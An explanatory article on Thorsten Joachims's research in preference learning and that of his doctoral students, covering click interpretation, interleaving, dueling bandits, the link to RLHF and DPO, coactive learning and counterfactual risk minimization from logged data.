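# Thorsten Joachims's influence on preference learning through his students and collaborators

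## Joachims's group, Filip Radlinski, and clicks read as preferences

Thorsten Joachims is a computer scientist who joined the faculty of Cornell University in 2001. Much of his work is in preference learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from their choices and comparisons. Search engines and recommender systems rely on it, as does reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of which output is better.

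Joachims grew up in Germany and studied at the University of Dortmund. As the web was getting started, he went to Carnegie Mellon University for a planned nine months with the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell, then returned to Germany for his doctorate. His early work was on support vector machines, which sort examples into classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In 2020 SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave him its Innovation Award. According to *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims* in SIGKDD Explorations, the award recognised his research on support vector machines, predicting structured outputs and human bias in search, and his methods for getting reliable preferences from behaviour and for ranking without bias and with guarantees of fairness. Joachims told the magazine that all of this work was about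 how systems learn from human behaviour while giving people information they can use.

Five of his doctoral students at Cornell developed much of this work with him.

| Doctoral student | Joint work with Joachims |
|---|---|
| Filip Radlinski | Clicks as preferences; interleaving |
| Yisong Yue | Dueling bandits; large-scale tests of interleaving |
| Adith Swaminathan | Learning from the logs of deployed systems |
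| Tobias Schnabel | Correcting bias in ratings and clicks |
| Ashudeep Singh | Fair exposure in rankings |

### What people look at before they click

A program that learns to rank search results needs examples of which results are better, and paying people to judge them is slow. Clicks are free and number in the millions, but it is hard to know what a click means. They are a form of implicit feedback, which is evidence of what people want that comes from their behaviour rather than from ratings they were asked to give.

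Learning from clicks is difficult partly because a search engine records how users respond to the results it shows, but not how they would have responded to others. Making repeated choices with such partial feedback is called a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler at a row of them learns the payout only of the machine just played. The engine chooses results according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is a query and the action is a list of results. Clicks are also subject to position bias, since people tend to look at and click results near the top of a list whatever their quality.

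In 1996, Joachims, Justin Boyan and Dayne Freitag built a search system that treated a click in the obvious way, as a vote for the page, and adjusted its ranking to bring clicked links nearer the top. By the early 2000s, Joachims doubted this interpretation. To find out what clicks indicate, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates as they used Google, and reported the results in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*.

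Thirty-four students took part, and the eye tracker produced usable recordings for 29. All were given the same ten questions, five asking for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asking for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students chose their own queries. A proxy server between them and Google logged every page and removed the ads. The researchers counted fixations, pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye rests on one spot and readers take in most of what they read. Five judges who had done none of the searching then ranked the results on each page, shown in random order, by how promising they looked from the title, snippet and address alone.

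The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, yet they clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result on top, or the students might have trusted Google to have done so.

A second round of 22 students, 16 of whom gave usable eye data, was designed to tell these apart. Some saw Google's own ranking, some saw it with the top two results swapped, and some saw all ten results in reverse. None suspected anything. Joachims, Granka and colleagues gave the fullest account in the 2007 version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, which added Radlinski as an author. They looked at the cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. In Google's normal order, where the judges preferred the first result, students chose it 19 times and the second once. Where the judges preferred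 the second, students still chose the first 5 times and the second only twice. With the top two swapped, the corresponding counts were 15 to 1 and 10 to 7. If students had gone by relevance alone, they would have chosen the better result equally often in either position.

The researchers called this trust bias. Position bias therefore has two sources, since people look less at lower results and favor the top result even among those they have looked at. The counts are small, coming from six students in the normal condition and five in the swapped one. Each student contributed several observations, so the significance tests (p = 0.003 in both conditions) probably overstate the evidence. But the effect had the same direction in both conditions, and the swapped condition rules out the explanation that Google's top results were simply better.

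Reversing the order of the results revealed a further distortion. Students reacted to the worse ranking by clicking lower on the page, with the average position of a clicked result moving from 2.66 to 4.03, but they also chose worse results. In the judges' ordering, where 1 is the best result on offer, the average clicked result fell from 2.10 to 2.45. A click on a page of poor results is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a click on a page of good ones, and no one knows in advance which kind of page a search engine has served.

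### Better than the one skipped

Clicks are still useful because of the order in which people read results. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 82.6% of the time and at the first 73.9% of the time. They had looked at the fourth in just under half of cases. So someone who clicks the third result has usually seen and passed over a higher one. Economists have long read purchases this way. Under the theory of revealed preference, a shopper's choice among the available options shows how the shopper values them, even though nobody can observe the value directly.

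Joachims and colleagues turned this into a rule they called "click > skip above", which treats each clicked result as better than every unclicked result above it. Suppose a page lists seven results and the user clicks the first, third and fifth. The rule yields three preferences: the third beats the second, the fifth beats the second, and the fifth beats the fourth. The click on the first result yields none, because the user skipped nothing above it. Trust bias does little harm here, since the rule records a preference only when a user's choice goes against the engine's order. The rule compares only results on the same page, so it doesn't show whether any of them is good.

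The preferences inferred from clicks matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two human judges agreed 89.5% of the time, which is roughly the highest accuracy to expect. Accuracy was 79.6% with the top results swapped and 83.0% with the results page in reverse order, and neither change was significant.

Other rules that sound just as sensible did much worse. The rule that a later click beats an earlier one, which assumes that people click more wisely as they go, held in 67.2% of cases in the first round and in only 28.6% on the reversed pages, although the second figure rests on very few pairs. The rule that a clicked result beats the unclicked one just below it reached 84.1% in the first round, but the researchers pointed out that this figure is misleading. A user who blindly clicked the top link every time would give this rule 62.4%, because Google's order is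 already decent.

Radlinski contributed the query chain, the series of searches a person makes in pursuit of one thing. Someone who types "oed", clicks nothing, then types "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result has probably revealed a good answer to the first query too. About 40% of the queries in the second round drew no click, so a method that ignores them discards much of the data. Eye tracking had shown that people nearly always look at the top two results, so the researchers assumed users had seen and rejected the first query's top two, and recorded the result clicked later as better than either. These preferences agreed with the judges 84.2% of the time and remained accurate on reversed pages. The method can also promote a page ranked far down the first query's list, which no comparison within a single results page could do.

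Joachims had already published a way of learning from such pairs, in 2002. Describe each result *d* for a query *q* by a list of numbers φ(*q*, *d*), for instance how many query words appear in its title, and score it by a weighted sum *w* · φ(*q*, *d*). Each preference then becomes an inequality. If the third result beat the second, the weights should satisfy

*w* · φ(*q*, *d*₃) > *w* · φ(*q*, *d*₂).

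Training a support vector machine means finding weights that satisfy as many of these inequalities as possible, by as wide a margin as possible. This doesn't require an absolute rating of any result.

Every preference the skipping rule produces contradicts the current ranking, because the preferred result always sits below the one it beat. The rule can therefore show that an engine ranked something wrongly, but never confirm that it ranked something correctly. This limitation comes from letting the engine decide the order, and someone who controls the order can make a fairer comparison.

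### Interleaving two rankings

The usual way to compare a new ranking method with an old one is an A/B test, which shows each ranking to a different group of users and compares averages. In the early 2000s, Joachims proposed interleaving, which mixes the results of both rankings into one list, shows it to everybody, and measures which ranking's results attract more clicks.

The mixing has to be fair, or position bias will decide the winner. In the original version, balanced interleaving, it goes like this:

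1. Toss a coin to decide which ranking has priority for this query.
2. Start at the top of both rankings. At each step, take the next result from whichever ranking has had fewer results considered so far. If they are level, take it from the one with priority.
3. Add that result to the combined list unless it is already there. Either way, move down one place in the ranking it came from.
4. Stop when one ranking runs out.

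However far down the combined list a user reads, the user has then seen almost equally deep into both rankings, to within one place.

Scoring the clicks starts with the lowest clicked result and its position in each original ranking. The smaller of these two position numbers is *k*. The ranking with more clicked results in its own top *k* wins, and equal counts are a tie.

*Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which ranking A is *a b c d g h* and ranking B is *b e a f g h*. The user sees *a b e c d f g h* if a coin toss puts A first, and *b a e c f d g h* if it puts B first. If the user clicks *b* and *e*, the lowest click is on *e*, which is second in B and absent from A, so *k* is 2 and the top two results of each ranking are compared. A's top two, *a* and *b*, received one click, while B's top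 two, *b* and *e*, received two, so B wins this query regardless of the coin toss.

Over many queries the outcomes reduce to a single number, with each tie counting as half a win:

Δ = (wins for A + ½ × ties) ÷ (all queries) − ½

If A wins 40% of queries, loses 30% and ties 30%, then Δ = 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.05, or 5%. A Δ of zero would mean no preference. If queries are independent, about 265 of them are enough for the expected result to reach the usual 95% significance threshold.

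Balanced interleaving can favour one ranking even when users have no preference, if one ranking is nearly a shifted copy of the other. Suppose A is *a b c*, B is *b c a*, and a user clicks one result at random. A wins if the user clicks *a*, and B wins if the user clicks *b* or *c*, so B wins two times out of three. In 2008, Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims introduced team-draft interleaving to fix this. It works like two captains picking teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranking picks first, each ranking picks its best result not yet taken, and a click on a result counts for the ranking that picked it. In the example, each ranking now picks one and a half results on average, so random clicks favour neither.

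### The arXiv experiment and the larger trials

The same three researchers then needed to know whether any of this detected real differences in quality. They tested it on the search engine of arXiv.org, the archive of scientific preprints, using its ordinary visitors as unwitting subjects. They deliberately made the engine's rankings worse in two series of steps, so that they knew the order from best to worst within each series. In one series, they swapped two of the top five results with results from further down the list, and then swapped four. In the other, they removed the extra weight the engine gave to fields such as titles and authors, and then shuffled the top results as well.

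They first tried eight absolute measures that site owners commonly watch, including the number of clicks, how often people rephrased their query and how often they gave up without clicking. None reliably followed the known order of the rankings. Even for the unaltered ranking, the measurements differed between two months. The interleaving tests got the order right, and their balanced and team-draft versions agreed.

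The researchers had borrowed the paired design from sensory analysis, the science of taste tests. A taster who can't score a drink consistently from one day to the next can still say which of two cups is sweeter. Clicks seem to work similarly, and a result from the eye-tracking study may explain why. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, the number of clicks per query fell only from 0.80 to 0.64. If reversing the results changes the measure by only a fifth, differences between users will hide the effect of a modest improvement. Interleaving removes most of those differences because the same person judges both rankings on the same query.

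The researchers acknowledged that they had shown the absolute measures to fail only with the amounts of data arXiv could supply. A commercial engine has vastly more traffic and might get a usable signal from simple counts. Interleaving might also work less well for the general public than for scientists looking for papers. Chapelle and colleagues, including Radlinski and Yue, investigated both possibilities with data from Yahoo, Bing and arXiv. They compared interleaving with the judgments of paid relevance judges and with the absolute click measures, estimated how much data each approach needed, and compared different versions of interleaving. They also made the test even more sensitive by learning from past experiments how much weight to give each kind of click. The Association for Computing Machinery listed the paper among its notable computing articles of 2012.

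Interleaving shows which of two rankings users prefer, but not whether either is good, so a company could pick winners for years among rankings that all miss what people need. It also compares only two rankings at a time. Deciding which pairs to compare among dozens of candidates became the dueling bandits problem, which Yue and Joachims went on to study.

Another limit is that people click based on a title and snippet, before they have seen the page. In the second round of the eye-tracking study, preferences from the skipping rule agreed 83.1% of the time with judges who had read the snippets and 78.2% with judges who had opened the pages. The gap is small, but interleaving does not close it. A ranking that favours pages with enticing captions will get more clicks than its pages deserve. Position bias is easier to deal with, and Joachims's group later found a way to correct for it by weighting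 clicks, without interleaving rankings.

Companies outside web search have mostly used interleaving as a filter before A/B testing. By 2017, Netflix engineers were interleaving many candidate recommendation algorithms with the current one, discarding the weaker ones within days, and running full A/B tests only on the rest. Airbnb had a similar process for its search results by 2022. Using both methods makes sense given the limits above, because interleaving quickly shows which list people prefer, while the slower A/B test measures what the company ultimately cares about, such as whether subscribers stay or guests book.

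Radlinski went on to Microsoft and then Google, where his interest shifted from preferences people reveal to preferences they put into words. In 2019 he, Krisztian Balog and others published a collection of conversations in which one person, playing a digital assistant, asked another about their taste in films. The assistants asked why someone liked a film and avoided leading questions, so that the answers would show how people describe their tastes in their own words. Four years later Radlinski, Balog, Scott Sanner and colleagues asked people both to name films they liked and to describe their tastes in a few sentences. A large language model given only the descriptions recommended films about as well as conventional methods given the titles, at least for new users with little history.

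## Yisong Yue and dueling bandits, from search engines to language models

Interleaving compares two rankings at a time. A company with twenty candidate rankings has 190 possible pairs, and every comparison that includes a poor ranking shows a real user poor results. Yisong Yue, then Joachims's doctoral student, worked on finding the best candidate while showing users as few bad ones as possible.

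### The K-armed problem

In 2009, Yue and three Cornell co-authors, Josef Broder, Robert Kleinberg and Joachims, gave this task a mathematical form in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. Their example is a company that installs a search engine on a customer's internal network and must choose among K built-in ranking methods. Each method is an "arm". In each round of a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two arms, or the same arm twice, and sees only which one wins, rather than the numerical payoff it would see in an ordinary bandit problem.

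The chance that arm *b* beats arm *b′* is

P(*b* beats *b′*) = ½ + ε(*b*, *b′*)

so ε = 0.1 means that *b* wins 60% of the time. The learner doesn't know any of these values at the start.

Regret, the total loss from not always choosing the best option, has two versions here. Suppose the best arm would beat one of the two chosen arms with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.3. Strong regret adds the two gaps, giving 0.4 for this duel, while weak regret counts only the smaller gap, 0.1. Strong regret suits interleaved search, where the user must read results from both rankings, while weak regret makes more sense when people can take the better option and ignore the other. The only duel without strong regret is the best arm against itself, which gives the learner no information, so the learner must incur some strong regret to learn which arm is best.

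Yue and colleagues assumed that the arms have a true order from best to worst and that the gaps between them fit that order. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A's margin over C must be at least as large as either of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. With margins of 0.05 for A over B and 0.10 for B over C, A's margin over C would have to lie between 0.10 and 0.15. One model that meets these conditions is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each arm a positive strength μ and sets

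P(*i* beats *j*) = μᵢ ÷ (μᵢ + μⱼ).

### Interleaved Filter

Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps one arm as the current candidate and tests the others against it:

1. Pick an arm at random as the candidate.
2. Duel the candidate once against each remaining arm, then go round again, keeping a win rate and a margin of error for each pairing.
3. Drop any arm that the candidate is beating by more than the margin of error.
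4. If some arm is beating the candidate by more than the margin of error, drop the candidate and promote the winner. Also drop every arm that was behind the old candidate, even if only slightly. Reset the counts and return to step 2.
5. When one arm is left, use it for all remaining rounds.

In the step Yue and colleagues called pruning, the algorithm drops the arms that were only slightly behind the old candidate. This carries little risk because the new candidate has clearly beaten the old one, and the pruned arms were losing to the old one. Under the assumption about ordered gaps, it is therefore very unlikely that any of them is better than the new candidate.

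The expected regret grows no faster than (K/ε) log T, where T is the number of rounds and ε is now the gap between the two best arms. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of duels, so separating two arms with a gap of ε takes roughly (log T)/ε² duels. The log T arises because a wrong final choice would add regret in every remaining round, so the chance of a mistake has to stay below 1/T. Each duel adds about ε of regret, so one match adds about (log T)/ε. Pruning keeps the expected number of matches proportional to K, which gives the bound. A first version of the algorithm without pruning had an extra factor of log K, because the candidate could change about log K times and had to be compared with a full set of challengers each time.

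Halving the gap between the two best arms doubles this bound. Increasing the number of rounds from a million to a trillion also only doubles it. Yue and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor across all such problems.

A knockout tournament, the obvious alternative to Interleaved Filter, can do far worse because it may pair two arms that are almost equally bad. Separating them takes a huge number of duels, and users get poor results in every one. Interleaved Filter avoids this because the best arm is among the challengers and soon eliminates a bad candidate.

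Many ranking methods have adjustable weights, which give an unlimited number of arms. Yue and Joachims proposed Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent for this case in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009). It changes the current weights by a step in a random direction and interleaves the two resulting rankings. If the changed version wins, the algorithm moves the weights a smaller step in that direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Total regret over T duels grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the guaranteed limit on average regret per duel halves when T rises sixteenfold. Yue and Joachims tested the method on Microsoft web search data, with 367 features describing each match between a query and a document. They used simulated users whose choices depended on expert relevance labels. After ten million comparisons, the best version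 scored 0.596 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect. A support vector machine scored 0.612, but it had much more information because it was trained directly on the labels. The simulated users all shared the same taste, and real users would vary more.

### When preferences are inconsistent

Real preferences don't always fit the order that Interleaved Filter needs. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, found an example on arXiv's search engine, where interleaving had compared six ranking methods. Method A beat B by 0.05 and B beat D by 0.06, so A should have beaten D by at least 0.06, but the measured margin was 0.04. Differences this small may be partly noise, but an algorithm whose guarantee depends on exact consistency is fragile either way. In simulations with larger violations, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than the number of arms. It could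 promote one slightly better arm after another until it had gone through nearly all of them.

Their new algorithm, Beat the Mean, repeatedly compares the arm with the fewest recorded duels with a randomly chosen remaining arm, rather than keeping a candidate. An arm's win rate estimates how well it does against the average remaining arm. When the worst arm's win rate is clearly below the best arm's, the algorithm drops the worst arm and deletes all its duels, so that the other win rates reflect only duels between remaining arms.

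The guarantee weakens as preferences become less consistent. Yue and Joachims measured inconsistency with a number γ, which is 1 when the old assumption holds and was 1.5 on arXiv (0.06/0.04). The regret bound is of order γ⁷(K/ε) log T, which matches the earlier bound at γ = 1 and is about 17 times as large at γ = 1.5. The algorithm's regret was also larger in simulations with inconsistent preferences, but it grew only in proportion to the number of arms and varied far less from run to run than Interleaved Filter's.

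Beat the Mean still assumes that some arm is best. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no such arm, so researchers later adopted two other definitions of success. A Copeland winner, a notion from voting theory, is an arm that beats the largest number of others. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of arms that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Each arm beats one other, so all three tie as Copeland winners. The von Neumann winner is a random mix of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. Against B, for instance, its advantage from playing A (0.6 × 0.1) cancels its disadvantage from playing C (0.2 × 0.3). Unlike the Copeland winner, the von Neumann winner depends on the size of the margins, but using it may mean showing different users different options. In 2015, Miroslav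 Dudík and colleagues used the von Neumann winner for contextual dueling bandits, in which the better option can depend on the situation, such as the query.

Yue later applied learning from comparisons to walking. At Caltech, he worked with Maegan Tucker, Ellen Novoseller and others on a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. In experiments they published in 2020, able-bodied volunteers tried one gait after another and reported which they preferred, which is easier than scoring each gait. They could also suggest improvements, such as a longer step. The algorithm used these preferences and suggestions to choose the next gait, and it consistently found settings that the wearers liked. The trials were small and didn't include people with paralysis, one of the groups these devices are meant to help.

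### The Bradley-Terry model and the ancestry of RLHF

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already trained simulated robots from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They trained one neural network to assign rewards that agreed with the answers, and a second to act so as to earn those rewards. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The first network's prediction for two clips with total rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ was

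P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*r*₁) ÷ (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the strength μ written as exp(*r*). A clip with one more point of reward than another should be preferred to it 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, much as Joachims's group had found interleaving more reliable than absolute click counts.

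Despite this resemblance, the references suggest that RLHF did not descend from dueling bandits. Christiano and colleagues credited Bradley and Terry for the model, work by Riad Akrour and others for the basic approach, and work by Aaron Wilson and others for the way of asking for comparisons. They did not cite Joachims, Yue, or any paper on dueling bandits.

The same is true of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that brought RLHF to general instruction-following. The researchers had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on all the pairs from each ranking with the same logistic formula. They then trained GPT-3 to earn high rewards and called the result InstructGPT. In 85% of comparisons, contractors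 preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. The paper cites no work by Joachims or Yue.

The nearest thing to a connection is that Ouyang and colleagues cited Lawrence and Riezler (2018) among many examples of human feedback used as a reward. Lawrence and Riezler's *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* applied learning from logs, another of Joachims's subjects, to a program that translates questions into a formal language. Reference lists can miss indirect influence, and Ouyang and colleagues took their method from earlier OpenAI work on continuing and summarising text. Still, neither paper offers evidence of direct borrowing from dueling bandits.

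The two fields also had different goals. A dueling-bandit algorithm is designed to limit how many bad options people see while it learns, because those people are customers. Ouyang and colleagues paid contractors to read bad answers and cared about the quality of the finished model, so regret, the central measure in Yue's work, was of little use to them.

A citation does appear in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to the usual RLHF procedure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. RLHF usually looks for a policy π that earns high rewards without moving too far from a reference model π₀. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the best such policy satisfies

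*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when people compare two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. The researchers could then adjust the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to the reference model.

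Rafailov and colleagues' discussion of related work cited the journal version of the K-armed paper and a 2013 paper on robot arms that Joachims co-wrote. They noted that in contextual dueling bandits the preferences arrive while the system is running, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed collection. Their derivation relies on Bradley-Terry and earlier results in reinforcement learning, and uses no dueling-bandit algorithm.

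The claim that dueling bandits and RLHF are the same kind of problem comes from Joachims's own group. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) described conventional RLHF as dueling-bandit feedback, because the model produces both answers and a person picks one. This describes the mathematics fairly, but it came seven years after Christiano and colleagues' paper and isn't evidence about where RLHF came from.

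Dueling bandits have had a more direct influence on the theory of RLHF. Theorists use the framework to work out how many comparisons a learner needs and what happens when some are wrong. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Qiwei Di, Jiafan He and Quanquan Gu studied contextual dueling bandits in which an adversary can reverse some of the answers, a problem motivated by the training of language models. They proved that the extra regret of their algorithm grows at most in proportion to the number of reversed answers. The paper uses both Yue's problem and its measure of success, but its regret bound applies to a simplified model and doesn't show that the algorithm would help a company train a chatbot.

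### Learning from edits

Paid comparisons are expensive, but people who use writing assistants already provide another kind of evidence when they correct a draft. In 2012, Pannaga Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced coactive learning, a way to learn from such corrections. The system proposes something, the user returns an improved version, and the system records that the user's version is better. That version needn't be the best possible. If a customer-service worker fixes two mistakes in a drafted reply but leaves an awkward sentence, the edit still counts as a preference.

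The theory measures the quality of an edit by α, the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If a draft is worth 4 points to the user, the best possible reply is worth 10 and the edited draft is worth 7, then α is 0.5. The algorithm doesn't use α or any of these values. The bound on regret is smaller when edits are better, and occasional edits that make things worse add to it. Coactive learning can need far less feedback than a dueling bandit because the user usually supplies a better alternative, while a dueling bandit has to find one by generating and testing alternatives itself.

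Tucker and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in CoRLL, an algorithm that treats each edited version as preferred to the original draft and learns from that preference with DPO. They tested it by training a 124-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews, a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant.

All the edits in these experiments came from "expert" language models, which the researchers trained for each task to play the user. In one version, the expert wrote several answers and returned the weakest one that still improved on the draft. In another, it rewrote only the draft's last few tokens (words or pieces of words). Rewriting the last five tokens of a summary was enough for the model being trained to learn. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on conventional pairs, with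 the expert choosing the better of two answers the model had written. GPT-4 then judged each trained model against the model it started from.

| Feedback during training | Summaries: win rate | Assistant: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Improved answers, no errors | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Improved answers, some worse than the draft | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Conventional pairs, no errors | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The second row is striking because more than 35% of the supposed improvements in summarisation, and more than 45% in the assistant task, were worse than the draft by the later stages of training. But coactive learning had an advantage in the comparison with conventional pairs, because its learner saw text written by a stronger model, while the other learner saw only its own text and the expert's choices. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating the expert. A real user might provide a similar advantage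 by knowing things the model doesn't, but might also edit carelessly or change a correct reply because the request had changed.

Ouyang and colleagues had also suggested in 2022 that labelers could edit answers instead of comparing them, without mentioning coactive learning.

Most chatbot users write another message instead of editing the answer, perhaps to complain or rephrase their request, much as search users reformulate a query. In 2025 Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi studied such replies in two large collections of real conversations. Training a model on what users objected to, and not only on the fact that they were unhappy, improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. The value of the feedback also depended heavily on the quality of the user's first prompt. A complaint after a vague request may be weak evidence of the answer's quality,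 since the model could have responded sensibly to what the user wrote and still missed what the user wanted.

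## Adith Swaminathan and learning from the logs of deployed systems

As they run, dueling bandit and coactive learning algorithms gather feedback from people. But most companies already have years of records from systems they have used, and learning from those records is cheap and doesn't expose anyone to an untested algorithm. Adith Swaminathan worked on learning from such records as Joachims's doctoral student.

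Logs are hard to learn from because, as in any bandit problem, the feedback is partial. Each record contains only a situation, the action the system took and the outcome of that action. Researchers call such records logged bandit feedback. The records are also unbalanced, because the old system chose some actions much more often than others. Using them to evaluate or train a different policy is called off-policy or counterfactual learning.

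### Reweighting the log

The usual correction relies on propensities. An action's propensity is the probability with which the system chose it at the time. Suppose a system shows ad A with probability 0.8 and ad B with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 visits it shows A 800 times and gets 40 clicks, and it shows B 200 times and gets 20. To estimate the click rate of a policy that always shows B, inverse propensity scoring divides each click on B by 0.2, so that it counts as five clicks, and averages over all the visits:

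(20 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 10%

The same sum for A gives 5%.

In this case, dividing B's 20 clicks by its 200 showings gives the same answer. The weights matter when the propensity depends on the visitor. Suppose B is a running-shoe ad and half of 1,000 visitors are runners. Runners are shown B 80% of the time and click on 20% of those showings. The other visitors are shown it 20% of the time and click on 2% of those showings. B then gets 80 clicks from runners and 2 from everyone else in 500 showings, a rate of 16.4%. But if everyone saw B, only 11% would click. Inverse propensity scoring gives the right figure, since (80 ÷ 0.8 + 2 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 11%.

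In general, for *n* records with situation *x*, action *a*, reward *r* and propensity *p*, the estimated value of a new policy π is

V(π) = (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ÷ *p*ᵢ

The ratio π ÷ *p* is the record's weight. The estimate is correct on average if the logged propensities are accurate and the old system had some chance of taking each action the new policy might take.

The estimate is correct on average, but it can be far off for any one log when propensities are small. Suppose the system also has an ad C, which it shows with probability 0.001. In 1,000 visits, C appears about once. If that visitor clicks, the click gets a weight of 1,000 and the estimated click rate for always showing C is 100%. If the visitor doesn't click, the estimate is 0%. A common remedy is to cap the weights. A cap of 100 would reduce the estimate after a click from 100% to 10%, but it would also make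 the estimate too low on average.

Statisticians had used this kind of weighting since 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed it for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. In 2011 Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li adapted doubly robust estimation, another statistical method, to learning from logs which actions to choose. This method uses a model to predict the reward of every action, then uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors. With enough data, its estimate is right if either the model or the propensities are right. Léon Bottou and colleagues applied counterfactual estimates to online advertising in 2013.

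### Counterfactual risk minimization

Earlier researchers had mostly used these estimates to choose among a few candidate policies. Swaminathan and Joachims wanted to search an infinite family of policies, as ordinary machine learning does. The danger is that among so many policies, some will look excellent because of a few heavily weighted records. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, proposed choosing a policy by its estimated risk plus a penalty for how uncertain that estimate is. Risk means expected loss, and a click can count as a loss of −1. The rule is to minimise

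R̂(π) + λ × √(*V*(π) ÷ *n*)

where R̂ is the estimated risk with capped weights, *V* is the variance of the weighted losses across the log, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one policy has an estimated click rate of 6% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and another has 8% with a standard error of 3 points. Plain inverse propensity scoring picks the second. With λ = 1, the scores become 5.8% and 5%, so the new rule picks the first. Policies close to the old one tend to have small variances because their weights stay near 1. The rule therefore allows a policy to depart from the old system where the log contains good evidence for the change.

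The penalty comes from a bound on how much worse a policy can be than it looks. With probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the family satisfies

R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + √(18 × *V*(π) × *Q* ÷ *n*) + 15 × *M* × *Q* ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *R* is the true risk, *M* is the cap on the weights, and *Q* grows with the richness of the family and the confidence required. Only the first two terms differ between policies, and they have the same form as the training rule. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) credits Swaminathan and Joachims with coining the term "counterfactual risk minimization". It also points out that when the variance *V* is small enough, the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* instead of the usual 1/√*n*.

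Their algorithm, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), scores each action with a weighted sum of features, as Joachims's ranking method did, and converts the scores into probabilities. Computing the variance penalty requires the whole log at once, which makes training slow, so POEM replaces the penalty with an upper bound that is a sum over individual records. It recalculates the bound after each pass through the data.

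Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels, such as news articles with several topics. They trained a weak classifier on 5% of the labelled examples and had it guess labels for the full training set four times. The log recorded each guess, its propensity and the number of wrong labels, but not which labels were wrong. On TMC, which has 22 possible labels, the weak classifier averaged 3.45 wrong labels per item. Plain inverse propensity scoring reduced this to 2.81 and POEM to 2.20. On LYRL, which has four possible labels, adding the penalty only reduced the average from 0.921 to 0.918, although POEM's advantage was statistically significant on all four datasets.

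These were simulated logs with exact propensities. The longer journal version, *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, added a test on a real information-retrieval problem.

### The self-normalized estimator

Later in 2015, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims reported a serious flaw in inverse propensity scoring, the estimate that POEM used. Adding the same constant to every loss can completely change which policy is chosen, even though it shouldn't affect which policy is best.

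In their artificial example, there are 1,000 possible situations and 1,000 possible actions, and one action is right in each situation. A right action has a loss of −2 and a wrong one −1. The old system chose at random, so every propensity is 0.001. In a small log where no situation occurs twice, a policy that repeats the logged actions gives every record a weight of 1,000. Its estimated loss is therefore −1,000 or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2. If 2 is added to every loss, right actions have a loss of 0 and wrong ones a loss of 1. A policy that avoids every logged action then gives every record a weight of zero, so its estimated loss is 0, the lowest possible. In both cases, the training procedure selects a policy because of which actions the old system happened to choose, regardless of their outcomes. They called this propensity overfitting.

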